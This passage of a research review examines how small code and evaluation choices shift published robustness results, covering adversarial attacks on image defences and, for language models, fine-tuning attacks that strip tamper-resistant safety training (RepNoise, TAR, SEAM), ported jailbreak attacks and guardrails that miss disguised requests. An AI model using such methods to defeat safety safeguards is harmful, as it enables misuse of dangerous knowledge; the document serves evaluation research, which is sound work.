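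Cinà and colleagues read the code and traced the ℓ₁ gap to one default: ART starts the search from five random points, while the original starts from one. More starting points normally make an attack stronger. But APGD looks for an adversarial example within a given ε, and AttackBench looks for the smallest ε that works, so it has to run APGD repeatedly. It halves ε after a success, doubles it after a failure, and then narrows the range. With five starting points, each run can use far more queries, and the search reaches its query limit before it gets to the small values of ε. The low score comes from the default and the query limit together, so a tester who used ART at one fixed ε with no limit would avoid the problem and might even do better than with the original.

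A reimplementation can also outperform the original code. On ImageNet, the version of APGD in a library called AdvLib scored 97% under the ℓ∞ norm, while the inventors' own code scored 39.1%. Under the ℓ₂ norm, the figures were 95.9% and 36.2%. The researchers point to the loss function, since AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default and the original uses cross-entropy. AutoAttack runs APGD with both losses, so this default doesn't affect its users, but it does affect anyone who runs APGD alone. People who treat an attack's reference implementation as the safe option may therefore underestimate how strong the attack can be, even though that code is the best record of what the inventors did.

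Other differences were simpler. Some ports of two older attacks use two backward passes to compute a difference between two gradients when one would do, which wastes part of the allowance. The researchers also found programming errors, including one attack that crashes unless its starting points already fool the model on every image. Users will notice a crash, but an unsuitable default produces a result that looks normal, which is why Cinà and colleagues advise practitioners to audit an attack's code before relying on it.

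### Computing the gradient of DiffPure

The disputed part of the attack on DiffPure is longer than one line, but here too the robustness figure changes when the tester computes the defence's gradient differently and leaves the defence itself unchanged.

DiffPure cleans an image with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. It adds enough random noise to mask a small adversarial perturbation, then removes the noise in dozens of steps, and a classifier labels the result. To attack this system, PGD needs a gradient through all of those steps. The usual way of computing this gradient stores the intermediate results of every step, and a graphics card soon runs out of memory.

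The DiffPure paper used the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a differential equation and obtains the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. This needs little memory and is exact in theory, but in practice the solver makes numerical errors. A diffusion model can also remove the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) computed the gradient through such a shortened process, called the surrogate process, which fits in memory, and used that gradient to attack the full defence. The table gives the paper's results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

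| Attack on DiffPure | How it gets a gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Ignores the cleaning step on the backward pass | 81.45% |
| PGD, averaged over random runs | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack | Surrogate process | 63.60% |
| PGD, averaged over random runs | Surrogate process | 46.84% |

Replacing an exact gradient that a computer could not calculate reliably with an approximate one that it could made the attack stronger by more than 27 percentage points. When both attacks used the surrogate process, averaged PGD left accuracy almost 17 percentage points lower than AutoAttack did. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's poor results on these defences to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and randomness.

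BPDA was the weakest attack, for much the same reason as in the first release of SABRE, although testers had been treating it as the strongest attack on diffusion-based defences. GDMP, another of these defences, had 75.59% accuracy under BPDA, and Lee and Kim reduced it to 24.06%.

They also tested SODEF, which doesn't use a diffusion model but whose authors had also relied on the adjoint method. The underlying classifier had 53.69% robust accuracy on its own. Adding SODEF appeared to raise this to 57.76% when measured with the adjoint method, but lowered it to 49.28% when measured with an ordinary gradient through the whole defence.

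Later researchers treated the surrogate figures as provisional. The full gradient can be computed with gradient checkpointing, in which the program stores only some of the intermediate results and recalculates the others as needed. This saves memory but takes more time. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used it and again found that DiffPure and GDMP were less robust than their authors had claimed. *ADBM* (2024) objects that the surrogate attack never computes the full gradient, and adds that a test of a randomised defence needs enough attack steps and enough random samples.

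Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested whether an attacker needs the gradient of the deployed defence at all. They built adversarial examples against a fast diffusion-based cleaner with only three denoising steps, then tried them on eight other cleaning defences, including DiffPure, without access to any of them. At ε = 4/255 the examples succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, and Wang and colleagues suggest that such defences may no longer offer reliable protection. This figure can't be compared with the 46.84%, because they used larger photographs and half the ε. The average also includes simple blurring and JPEG compression, and the attacker knew the classifier behind the cleaning step. Still, because the attack works without the gradients of the defences it targets, their developers have little room to dispute the result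 by arguing about how to compute those gradients.

### Returning the last point or the best one

The last group of edits changes only which result the tester records, not the defence or the search. Pintor and colleagues use the term "silent success" for an attack that reaches an adversarial example during its search but returns a later point that is not adversarial.

They found the flaw in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks: CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. AutoAttack has a related problem, because it returns the original image when it finds no successful attack. This is harmless in a direct attack, but some testers run AutoAttack on a stand-in model and then try the resulting images on the real defence. Whenever AutoAttack fails on the stand-in, they test the defence on an unaltered image.

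The fix is a few lines of code that store the best point so far, and it can go in a wrapper outside the attack. Its effect depends on the defence. On k-Winners-Take-All, which has a very noisy loss, the original attack left 67% accuracy. Counting the silent successes (23% of all images) correctly would by itself lower this to about 44%. Pintor and colleagues lowered it to 9%, but they also averaged the gradients and ran the attack for longer, so the 9% doesn't show the effect of this flaw alone.

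For a defence that randomly transforms each image, 33% of the images were silent successes, and the reported accuracy was 32%. Because the defence's outputs are random, some of those successes may have been luck, so the flaw may not account for the whole result even though the two figures nearly match. The repaired attack also averaged its gradients, and it reduced accuracy to zero.

On an ordinary adversarially trained network, the flaw made no difference. PGD moved steadily towards higher loss, so its last point was as good as any, and accuracy was 48%. The same was true of most of the models in the study, since the original attack had silent successes on two out of nine. The researchers still think everyone who tested a defence with these libraries should test it again.

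### How often a small edit matters

That count of two in nine is unusual in this literature because it includes models that showed no effect. Most of the other cases were examined because something already looked wrong. Carlini looked into SABRE after seeing impossible figures in the paper, and Lee and Kim chose defences whose gradients they already distrusted. The unfrozen batch-normalisation layers in the evaluation by Sarkar and colleagues were found only after a test failed. These cases prove that editing a line or two can overturn a published result, but they can't show how often it would. The nine models aren't a fair sample either, since Pintor and colleagues picked most of them for their known faults.

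Other evidence suggests that many edits have little effect. In AttackBench, an attack's original code and its AdvLib port often scored about the same, so the researchers list them together. Even replacing the whole attack with AutoAttack lowered accuracy by no more than ten percentage points for most of the fixed-output models that Croce and Hein tested.

Large effects occur mostly in defences that affect the gradient in unusual ways, such as through rounding, noise, long chains of cleaning steps or very noisy losses. In these defences, unlike in standard adversarially trained networks, the size of a code change doesn't predict the size of its effect. To estimate reliably how often small changes have large effects, someone would need to apply the same few edits to a set of defences chosen before anyone knew the results, and also publish the cases where nothing changed.

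## How far small changes move results for language-model safeguards

Testing a language model takes more steps than testing an image classifier, which ends when the model picks a label. Changing the code for any of these steps can change the score even if the safeguard stays the same. The program first puts a request into a prompt and usually wraps it in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. The model then writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It either always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), so the same prompt gives the same reply, or picks at random among likely tokens (sampling). Finally, a judge, often another language model, decides whether the reply counts as a failure.

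### Two safeguards against fine-tuning

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can fine-tune these models, or train them further on their own examples. Very little fine-tuning can make a model stop refusing harmful requests, even if its developers trained it to refuse them. Researchers have therefore tried to build safeguards that withstand fine-tuning. Testing such a safeguard adds another stage to the pipeline, because the attack is itself a training run.

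RepNoise, by Rosati and colleagues, trains a model until its internal representations of harmful questions and answers resemble random noise. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacked copy still does badly on a restricted subject.

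The two teams measured success differently. Rosati and colleagues used a classifier that scores how harmful the model's answers are, from 0 to 1. Tamirisa and colleagues mainly used WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%, and the safeguard is meant to keep the model's score there.

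Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested both safeguards. They began with the original authors' code and released checkpoints, changing as little as they could. Then they varied the order of the training examples, the training code, the training settings and the prompt format.

### Running the same attack five times

Rosati and colleagues' code presented the training examples in a fixed order and used greedy decoding, so it gave the same result on every run. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published results with these settings. They then turned on one option, which shuffles the examples, and ran each attack five times with different random seeds.

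The published RepNoise results fell within the range of the new ones. But at two of the three learning rates (which set the size of each training step), the most harmful of the five attacked models scored almost the same as a model without RepNoise.

TAR gave a similar result. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that, of three attacks in their paper, two failed completely and one partly succeeded, raising accuracy on the biology questions to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with the TAR code, all three raised accuracy above 60% at least once. The safeguarded model scores about 25% before an attack, and Tamirisa and colleagues report 70.5% for the undefended model.

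The original figures were therefore accurate, but they came from unrepresentative runs. An attacker who fails can shuffle the data and train again. If one run in four succeeds, an attacker who tries five times has a 76% chance (1 − 0.75⁵) of succeeding at least once.

Keeping the worst of several results is much easier to justify here than for a classifier with random outputs, because the randomness is in the attacker's training run, and an attacker who gets a successful run keeps the resulting model. The test also has too many questions for lucky guessing to explain a rise from 25% to over 60%.

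### Replacing the training code

The RepNoise and TAR teams had each written their own code for the fine-tuning attack. Qi and colleagues replaced it with a widely used Hugging Face training program, keeping the same checkpoints and training settings. RepNoise then did no better than the undefended model, and this result was more consistent than with the original code. The attacks on TAR also generally became more stable.

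This comparison is less controlled than the one with shuffled data. Qi and colleagues describe the training program as the only difference, but the appendix to the conference version of their paper, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), lists others. The original RepNoise code computed the training loss on the question, the answer and the padding (filler that makes all the examples equally long), so the attack partly trained the model to predict filler. The new code computed the loss on answers only. It also sampled the model's replies during testing, whereas the original used greedy decoding. Each of these changes could have contributed to the stronger attack.

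The appendix lists a second problem in the RepNoise code: 75.3% of the test questions also appeared in the data for training the safeguard and for attacking it. It is hard to guess which side this favours, because both the safeguard and the attack used those questions. Qi and colleagues kept the overlap in their main comparison to stay close to the original, and ran a separate test on data with no overlap. They also asked the developers of both safeguards to confirm that the new code was correct.

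Training settings also mattered. One of the original attacks on TAR sometimes failed, but it succeeded consistently after Qi and colleagues switched to a learning-rate schedule that Tamirisa and colleagues had not tried. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works partly by making the attacker's training numerically unstable. If so, it resembles gradient masking, since it hinders the attacker's usual search without removing the weakness. The model's accuracy on the restricted biology questions also largely recovered even after training on data that was supposed to contain none of that knowledge, so the knowledge had probably never left the model.

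### The chat template and a replacement checkpoint

The clearest example of a prompt format changing a safety score comes from the first TAR checkpoint. The standard WMDP test gives the model each question without a chat template and takes the letter (A, B, C or D) that the model scores highest as the next token as its answer. On this test the checkpoint scored about 25%, as though it had lost the restricted knowledge.

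Qi and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged and wrapped the same questions in its official chat template. The model then tended to reply in sentences that did not begin with an answer letter, so the usual scoring no longer suited its answers. Accuracy was above 45% whether GPT-4o or a person read the full replies to identify the chosen option.

The rise comes from combining the template with the new way of reading answers. A tester who added the template but kept the old scoring might have missed the rise, because the model's choice could come several words into the reply.

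In October 2024, shortly before Qi and colleagues published, Tamirisa and colleagues posted a notice in the TAR code repository. They had found data contamination and trained a new checkpoint, which they asked people to use for evaluations. Qi and colleagues explain that the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities had contained many biology examples, so training had protected some of what it should have removed. They tested both checkpoints, and the chat template no longer raised the score on the new one.

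The second checkpoint also had problems. Qi and colleagues asked both checkpoints 100 harmless biology questions, such as what microbiology is, and used a small language model, GPT-2, to measure how unnatural the replies were. This measure, called perplexity, is lower for fluent text. The undefended model scored 3.8, the first checkpoint 5.0 and the second 16.4, and many of the second checkpoint's replies were nonsense. The table gives some of their other results, in per cent.

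| Test | No safeguard | First TAR checkpoint | Second TAR checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |

Tamirisa and colleagues had measured the loss of general ability under this version of TAR with MMLU, a multiple-choice test, on which the model's score falls by about ten points. The model lost most of its ability on tests that require it to write out an answer. A model that writes nonsense may also score badly on questions about weapons without having forgotten anything, so part of TAR's apparent success could be due to general damage.

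Like SABRE's successive releases, TAR's replacement weights raise the question of which version a critic should test. The TAR team handled the change better. They named a specific fault, published new weights promptly, and left the old ones available. Qi and colleagues used the new checkpoint by default, as the TAR team had asked, and reported results for the old one where the two differed. Together, the results show that the repair removed one weakness but made the model worse at ordinary biology.

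### An average over 26 attacks

The TAR paper tests its safeguard more widely than most. Its current version reports up to 26 fine-tuning attacks with different data, learning rates, optimisers and batch sizes, repeated with several seeds. Averaged over all of them, TAR's accuracy on the biology questions rose from 28.1% before the attacks to 35.2% after. Four other methods started between 29.9% and 50.4% and ended between 61.3% and 66.0%. TAR's accuracy rose from 23.6% to 28.6% on cybersecurity and did not rise on chemistry.

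An attacker can choose the strongest attack, so an average across attacks can understate the risk. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 30% and two others raise it to 65%. The mean is 32.5%, but anyone who uses either of the two stronger attacks gets 65%.

Qi and colleagues made this criticism of an earlier version of the paper, which listed 28 attacks. Twenty of them used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset, with different settings. Only two used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, and both teams found that LoRA largely defeated the safeguard. The mean therefore depended heavily on how many near-copies of the unsuccessful attacks the list included.

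Tamirisa and colleagues do not seem to have published a point-by-point reply, but their claims have narrowed. Qi and colleagues quote the earlier version of the paper as claiming resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 training steps. In the current version, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to attacks of hundreds of steps, say that resistance to LoRA-style methods and some unfamiliar learning rates varies, and thank Qi and several co-authors for discussions. They also argue that developers can patch particular weaknesses once testers find them. They are left with the modest claim that TAR usually held up better than the alternatives under the attacks they tried.

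### How many attempts count

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR again, along with SEAM, a safeguard designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. They used two simple attacks that involve no fine-tuning. According to their summary, attack success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the safeguard and the benchmark.

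The stronger attack has 96 possible configurations on the largest model, and Kuo and colleagues count a request as a success if any of them works. They also report the success rates, shown in the table, for an attacker who may try only a few configurations chosen at random.

| Safeguard and benchmark | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | All 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM, AdvBench | 4% | 16% | 49% | 96% |
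| SEAM, BeaverTails | 4% | 16% | 39% | 73% |
| TAR, AdvBench | 13% | 35% | 52% | 68% |
| TAR, BeaverTails | 5% | 12% | 19% | 26% |

On AdvBench, the same attack on the same SEAM model succeeds 4% or 96% of the time, depending on how successes are counted. The 96% figure is more realistic here. When Kuo and colleagues chose the best attack configuration using separate requests, a single attempt succeeded 84% of the time. An attacker who has the model's weights can make that choice in private, so testing a randomly chosen configuration understates the danger.

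Counting many attempts also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in 96 harmless replies is 1 − 0.99⁹⁶, or 62%. Mistakes on similar replies are probably not independent, so the real effect should be smaller, but a judge that is accurate enough for one attempt may not be accurate enough for 96. Checking the successes by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did for their attacks, would show how much this matters.

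The results for TAR are less certain. The paper gives the HarmBench success rate of the full 96-configuration attack as 33% in one table and 77% in another, although it describes them as the same search. The AdvBench figures also differ, at 62% and 68%. TAR's HarmBench score was 29% with no attack, so the summary's starting point of below 10% does not hold for that benchmark. A rise from 29% to 33% would mean the attack barely worked on HarmBench, while a rise to 77% would mean TAR failed badly.

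Kuo and colleagues also trained their own copies of both safeguards, whereas Qi and colleagues tested the released checkpoints. They trained SEAM on different data from the original, to match TAR, and used the version of TAR that protects refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported only a modest benefit from that version, with jailbreaks succeeding 63.9% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. They had also trained it with different settings from those Kuo and colleagues used. The 2026 results therefore come from close variants of the two safeguards. The SEAM variant did very little against the stronger attack (96% on AdvBench, compared with 97% with no safeguard), so a different training recipe would have to help a great deal to change the conclusion.

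Researchers also dispute the threat model. Tamirisa and colleagues define tampering as any direct change to the weights, but say they consider only fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues reply that people who download a model can do whatever they like with it, and will probably try the easiest method first. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes a similar argument. By the usual rule, an attack outside the stated threat model does not refute TAR's claim about fine-tuning, but it does show that the claim covers less than a developer would need to release weights safely.

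### Thirty ported attacks

Building a common harness for jailbreaks requires porting many published attacks, and until recently there was little evidence of how closely such ports match the originals. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents read a paper, write the attack as a module for a shared harness, and check the module against the paper. They ported 30 attacks, 22 of them with help from the official code, and compared each port's success rate with the published one under settings as close to the original as they could manage.

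On average, the ports scored 0.26 percentage points higher than the papers reported. This average is a poor measure of each port's accuracy, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. For example, the port of an attack called SATA-MLM scored 20 points too high and the port of another, called ISA, scored 16 points too low, but their average gap is only +2 points.

The mean absolute gap, which ignores direction, is more useful. Fang and colleagues report it as 5.7 points, but three of the gaps in their results table don't match the success rates printed beside them. Recalculating all 30 gaps from those rates gives 5.9 points and leaves the signed mean at +0.26. Eighteen of the ports are within five points of the published figure, and six are more than ten points away.

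Chance explains some of these differences. If an attack's true success rate is 80% and a test uses 100 requests, two runs of identical code could easily differ by four or five percentage points. Without repeating the test, nobody can tell whether a gap of that size comes from a small error in the port or from chance. The gaps of 14, 16 and 20 points are harder to attribute to chance.

Fang and colleagues also treated low and high results differently. If a port scored more than ten points below the paper's reported result, a second agent looked for the cause and tried to repair the code. The system kept the repaired version unless it scored lower. A port that scored far above the reported result got no such review.

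This rule can distort an average. Suppose two ports have gaps of −15 and +15, so their mean is zero. If a repair moves the low one to −5 and nobody examines the high one, the mean becomes +5. In this study the rule happened to move the average towards zero. The six ports that went through the repair had an average gap of −16.2 beforehand. Without the repairs, the overall mean would have been between −1.5 and −2, and the mean absolute gap about 7.5. Keeping the better of two results also favours lucky runs, since a repair that changes nothing important will sometimes score higher by chance.

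The asymmetry exists because a port that falls far short probably contains a mistake, and a weak attack makes every model in the harness look safer than it is. But a port that scores too high is not a faithful copy either. Fang and colleagues attribute SATA-MLM's extra 20 points partly to stronger retries and fewer invalid replies, which are improvements to the attack. The improved version is still good evidence about a model. It would mislead only in a comparison of SATA-MLM with other attacks, where the method's score would include the port's improvements. In four of the six gaps above ten points, the port scored higher.

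Fang and colleagues tested how much a reference implementation helps by porting five attacks twice, once with the official code and once from the paper alone. The mean success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it. The published mean was 77.0%, so the ports with code were about nine points above it and those without were about ten points below. Access to the code made the attacks much stronger but, on average, hardly any closer to the published results. The five include the ports with the largest gains over their papers, so the pattern may not hold for all 30 ports.

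For three of the ported attacks, Fang and colleagues also changed the judge, using GPT-4o where the original papers had relied on humans. The results for these ports differ from the published figures by −6.0, +2.0 and −4.2 points. Nobody scored the same replies with both kinds of judge, so it is unclear how much of each difference comes from the code.

### The text a guardrail reads

A guardrail is a separate program that reads each request before the model does and can block it. If the guardrail lets a request through, the model may still refuse it. Papers usually add the two kinds of refusal together and credit the total to the guardrail. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counted them separately.

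Anyone who runs the test can easily separate the guardrail's blocks from the model's own refusals. When the guardrail blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never receives the request. An exact text match therefore finds every block, and a judge counts the model's refusals among the remaining replies. If the guardrail blocks b requests and the model refuses m, the guardrail's share of the refusals is b/(b + m).

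The study's attacks disguise a harmful request before sending it, so a deployed guardrail receives only the disguised text. With this input, the guardrail WildGuard blocked 28 of 100 requests and the model behind it refused another 34, so the guardrail accounted for 45% of the 62 requests stopped. Across two models and two disguises, the guardrail's share ranged from 41% to 45%, which means the model stopped more requests than the guardrail did.

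When the harness gave WildGuard the original request while the model still received the disguised one, WildGuard blocked 98 of 100 requests and the model refused about one more, so the guardrail accounted for 99% of refusals. Attack success fell to 1%, from between 25% and 48%. About 70 of the 98 blocks depended on the original request, which the guardrail would never have in use, because the disguise would then be pointless. The 0% in the title comes from requests sent as images. A guardrail that reads only text does not receive these, so the model made every refusal in that setting.

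Few readers would spot the difference, because a results table would describe all three settings in the same way. According to Zhang and colleagues, the cause is usually the structure of the code. The reference implementation they examined builds every stage from one prompt field, so it cannot store the attacker's text separately from the benchmark request. A stage that should read the attacker's text can end up reading the benchmark request instead, and anyone who ports such code faithfully copies the error. They found the same gap in four other released harnesses and in the benchmark itself.

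The size of the effect depends on what a defence does with the text. The effect was large for guardrails that block requests, smaller for ECSO, which checks an answer and can generate a new one from a written description of the image, and absent for a defence that takes a vote among several replies. Even so, ECSO's largest measured benefit, a 63-point cut in attack success, shrank to three points when it read only what the attacker had sent, a difference within the range of chance. Zhang and colleagues repeated the main comparison across the three kinds of defence and got the same ordering, so the ordering is unlikely to be an accident of one run. The audit identifies code in which the error can occur but does not count the published figures that contain it.

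The model might have refused many of the blocked requests anyway, so a guardrail responsible for 45% of the refusals has not necessarily prevented 45% of the harm. Measuring the guardrail's benefit requires another run without it, and Zhang and colleagues report such a run separately.

To find this fault, the tester has to log what each component received and compare it with what the attacker sent, because reproducing the published score would not reveal it.

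## Whether one test in many codebases is still the same test

Although Zimmermann and colleagues changed as little as they could in the thirteen codebases, they had to make some choices separately for each defence. Their main result is that eleven of the thirteen evaluations failed, and they count these failures together as though the test were the same each time. But if the binarization test was harder in some codebases than in others, an attack could have failed because of the test's settings rather than because the attack was weak, or passed because the test was too easy.

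### How the settings differed

| Setting | Usual choice | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Random inner points per image | 999 | 9,999 for Zhang and Wang |
| Planted boundary points per image | 1 | 10 for Zhang and Xu |
| Permitted change, ε | 8/255 | 0.01 for Shan and colleagues |
| New last layer | One two-class linear readout | Several readouts for Verma and Swami; two class prototypes for Pang and colleagues |
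| Versions of the test to pass | One | Two for each of the three defences with detectors |
| Images skipped | None | A few for mixup inference |

Only five of the thirteen defences had the usual choice in every row.

More inner points make the test harder, because the readout learns to give the harmless label to more of the ball, while more boundary points make it easier, because there are more planted examples to find. Two defences had unusual numbers of points, but these numbers probably don't explain either result. The original attack on Zhang and Xu's defence failed even though it had ten planted examples to find instead of one, and the attack on Zhang and Wang's defence passed despite about ten times the usual number of inner points.

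The other exceptions are harder to assess. Nobody has measured whether a test built from two prototypes is harder than one with an ordinary linear readout. Tests with identical settings may also differ in difficulty, because each defence has its own feature extractor, and 999 inner points may restrict one set of features much more than another.

Mixup inference combines each image with other randomly chosen images before classifying it, so the same image's features change between runs. The readout may label the planted example correctly when training ends and then mislabel it during the attack. The guarantee that an adversarial example exists is therefore weaker for a randomised defence than for the others. A tester can measure how reliable the planted example is by running it through the model many times and counting how often the readout labels it correctly.

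### How hard to make the test

The readout divides images with a flat surface in feature space, and many surfaces would separate the planted example from the inner points. The researchers choose among them by changing the readout's bias, a constant in its weighted sum, which moves the surface without tilting it. Suppose that, measured at right angles to the surface, the nearest inner point is at 0 and the planted example is at 10. With the surface at 5, every image beyond it counts as adversarial, but with the surface at 9.99, an attack has to get almost as far as the planted example.

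Zimmermann and colleagues used the equivalent of 9.99. This is less harsh than it sounds, because the planted example is only a random corner of the cube, and an attack with useful gradients should often find images with higher values.

They show the effect of moving the surface for one defence, by Mustafa and colleagues, which constrains a network's internal features. The original PGD attack had left this defence with 32.32% robust accuracy, APGD with 8.16%, and FAB, another of AutoAttack's four attacks, with 0.71%. As the surface moved towards the planted example in the binarization test, PGD, APGD and random search all succeeded less often, while FAB kept succeeding on every image. For this defence at least, where the tester puts the surface affects only the weaker attacks' scores.

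The researchers therefore recommend that the tester start with the hardest settings and ease them until the attack succeeds on nearly every image. If no settings allow this, the attack fails the test. Otherwise, the tester runs random search on the same two-class model, and the attack passes only if it does much better. The researchers recommend starting with hard settings because they consider overrating an attack more dangerous than underrating it. But a test that is too hard can fail a good attack, since the planted example may be harder to find than the adversarial examples in the original model.

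In the appendix, the researchers say they adjusted the difficulty until random search did not succeed too often, which differs from the recommended rule. The random-search rule depends only on the model, but the recommended rule depends on the attack and could therefore give two attacks on the same defence different tests. The settings are so similar across defences that the researchers probably relied mainly on random search. They list one group of settings for each defence, which suggests that the original attack and the stronger one faced the same test.

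### What 400 random tries can measure

Neither rule sets a numerical threshold for "too often". The sensitivity of the random search depends on the number of draws, n, and the share of draws that are adversarial, p. One draw misses with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws find at least one adversarial example with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table compares 400 draws, the number the researchers used, with 20.

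| Adversarial share, p | Success with 20 draws | Success with 400 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 33% |
| 0.35% | 7% | 75% |
| 1% | 18% | 98% |

If p, the chance that a single draw is adversarial, rises from 0.1% to 0.35%, random search with 400 draws succeeds on about three quarters of the images instead of a third. A small change in the volume of adversarial points can therefore determine whether a test looks hard or easy.

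Including the cube's corners among the sampled points made random search succeed much more often, so a tester who left them out would underestimate how easy the test was.

The column for 20 draws is relevant because the main text bases the number of random draws on the number of times the attack queries the model, which gives about 20 draws for PGD with 20 steps. If p is 0.35%, a tester who follows the main text will measure 7% and think the test suitably hard, while one who follows the appendix will measure 75% and think it too easy. A random-search rate therefore means little without the number of draws. Matching the attack's number of queries shows whether the attack uses them better than chance, while a fixed number of draws makes it easier to compare the difficulty of different models.

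### Building the test from the paper alone

A port written from the paper could go wrong in several places, including the number of draws and the values of ξ and η. The appendix swaps these two values, printing ξ as 1.75 and η as 0.05, and Zimmermann and colleagues left the error in three successive versions, from April 2022 onwards.

With ε at eight brightness steps, using the printed ξ would allow inner points up to 14 steps from the image, farther than the planted example. A programmer would probably notice that. Swapping the symbols back to fix it would put all the inner points within 0.4 steps of the image, whereas the researchers probably meant 7.6. The code would run normally and the readout would separate the points easily. But the readout would learn nothing about most of the ball, so the test would probably be easier than the one in the study.

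The appendix also says that inner points come from the whole cube, which conflicts with a limit of 0.95ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the chance that a random point in the cube changes every value by at most 0.95ε is 0.95³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻⁶⁸. This conflict probably matters less than the swapped symbols, since the average value moves by 4.0 steps when points come from the whole cube and 3.8 steps with the 0.95ε limit.

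A third symbol, κ, sets the position of the surface, but its definition contradicts a figure caption in the same paper. Zimmermann and colleagues define κ as the distance from the planted example to the surface, as a fraction of the distance from the planted example to the nearest inner point, and set it to 0.999. Read literally, this puts the surface at 0.01 in the example above, right next to the inner points, and makes the test almost as easy as possible. According to their figure caption, however, a larger κ puts the surface closer to the planted example, which gives 9.99. The caption must be right, because they describe their choice as a way to make the test harder.

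Two careful programmers could therefore read the same paper and build tests that differ greatly in difficulty. Copying the released code avoids this, at least for defences whose structure resembles one of the thirteen.

### Whether adjusting the test spoils the comparison

A test that changes from one defence to the next is a poor basis for comparing scores. The attack by Yang and colleagues scored 0.26 and the one by Sarkar and colleagues scored 0.04, but this does not show that the first attack was better, because the two searched for different kinds of planted example in different models.

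Zimmermann and colleagues can reply that they give each evaluation a pass or a fail and never rank defences or attacks. An evaluation passes if its attack can find an adversarial example that is known to exist. Two evaluations can both fail even if one test was harder than the other, just as two programs can both fail tests written specially for them.

This reply works better for failures than for passes. If an attack fails even after the tester has eased the settings, the adjustment can't explain the failure, because it favoured the defenders. A pass is less informative, since the tester may have made the test too easy. On their project page, Zimmermann and colleagues say that passing gives "compelling evidence" that an attack is strong enough. In the paper they call passing a necessary condition, which is the more defensible claim.

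Even a failure could result from the test itself, if no attack could have passed with those settings. For seven of the eleven defences whose original evaluations failed, a stronger attack passed, so the test was passable. FAB's perfect score shows the same for an eighth, the defence by Mustafa and colleagues. For the other three (mixup inference, Zhang and Xu's defence, and the defence by Shan and colleagues), no attack in the study is known to have passed.

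### Scores near the pass mark

The pass mark of 0.95 is a choice, and scores close to it are uncertain. With 512 images, the standard error of a score s is √(s(1 − s)/512), which is 0.0096 when s is 0.95. A measured score of 0.95 is therefore compatible with a long-run success rate from about 0.93 to 0.97.

An attack needs 487 successes out of 512 to pass. One that succeeds on 94% of such images in the long run will pass by chance about one time in six, while one with a true rate of 96% will fail about one time in eight. If the defence has a detector, the attack has to pass both versions of the test, and the 96% attack will fail at least one of them about one time in four. The same pass mark is therefore somewhat stricter for defences with detectors.

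Zimmermann and colleagues report no error bars because, they say, their sample was large enough for the overall result to vary little between runs. This is clearly right for the two defences that nobody had broken before, since their scores of 0.04 and 0.26 are more than 30 standard errors below the 0.95 mark. Sampling error matters only for evaluations close to that mark. Error bars would also reflect only the random choice of images and points used in the test. They would not show whether the surface was in the wrong place for every image, which could change a weak attack's score much more.

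### Two flawed evaluations that passed

The evaluations of EMPIR and of Zhang and Wang's defence passed, although both had given much too high a figure for robust accuracy.

EMPIR's evaluation contained a labelling mistake that led a sound attack to correct some of the model's errors. The evaluation still passed the binarization test because the mistake has no effect there, however hard the tester makes the test. If a model mislabels 20 of 100 images and such an attack corrects ten of them, those ten alone make the reported accuracy ten points too high. A small additional test could have exposed the mistake by giving the evaluation some images that the model already mislabels and checking that they all still count as failures of the defence after the attack.

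Critics can make integration mistakes of this kind too. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) correct an error in an earlier version of their report, which used an attack that ran in several stages. The attack's search worked, but the surrounding code measured the permitted change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. After enough stages, the images had moved up to ten times as far as the threat model allowed.

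Zhang and Wang's defence passed for a different reason. Random search succeeded on more than 75% of the images, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder, even with 9,999 inner points, though they think that many more might have helped. If the chance p that one random draw succeeds was the same for every image, it was at least 0.35%, and about 850 random draws alone would be enough to reach the pass mark of 0.95.

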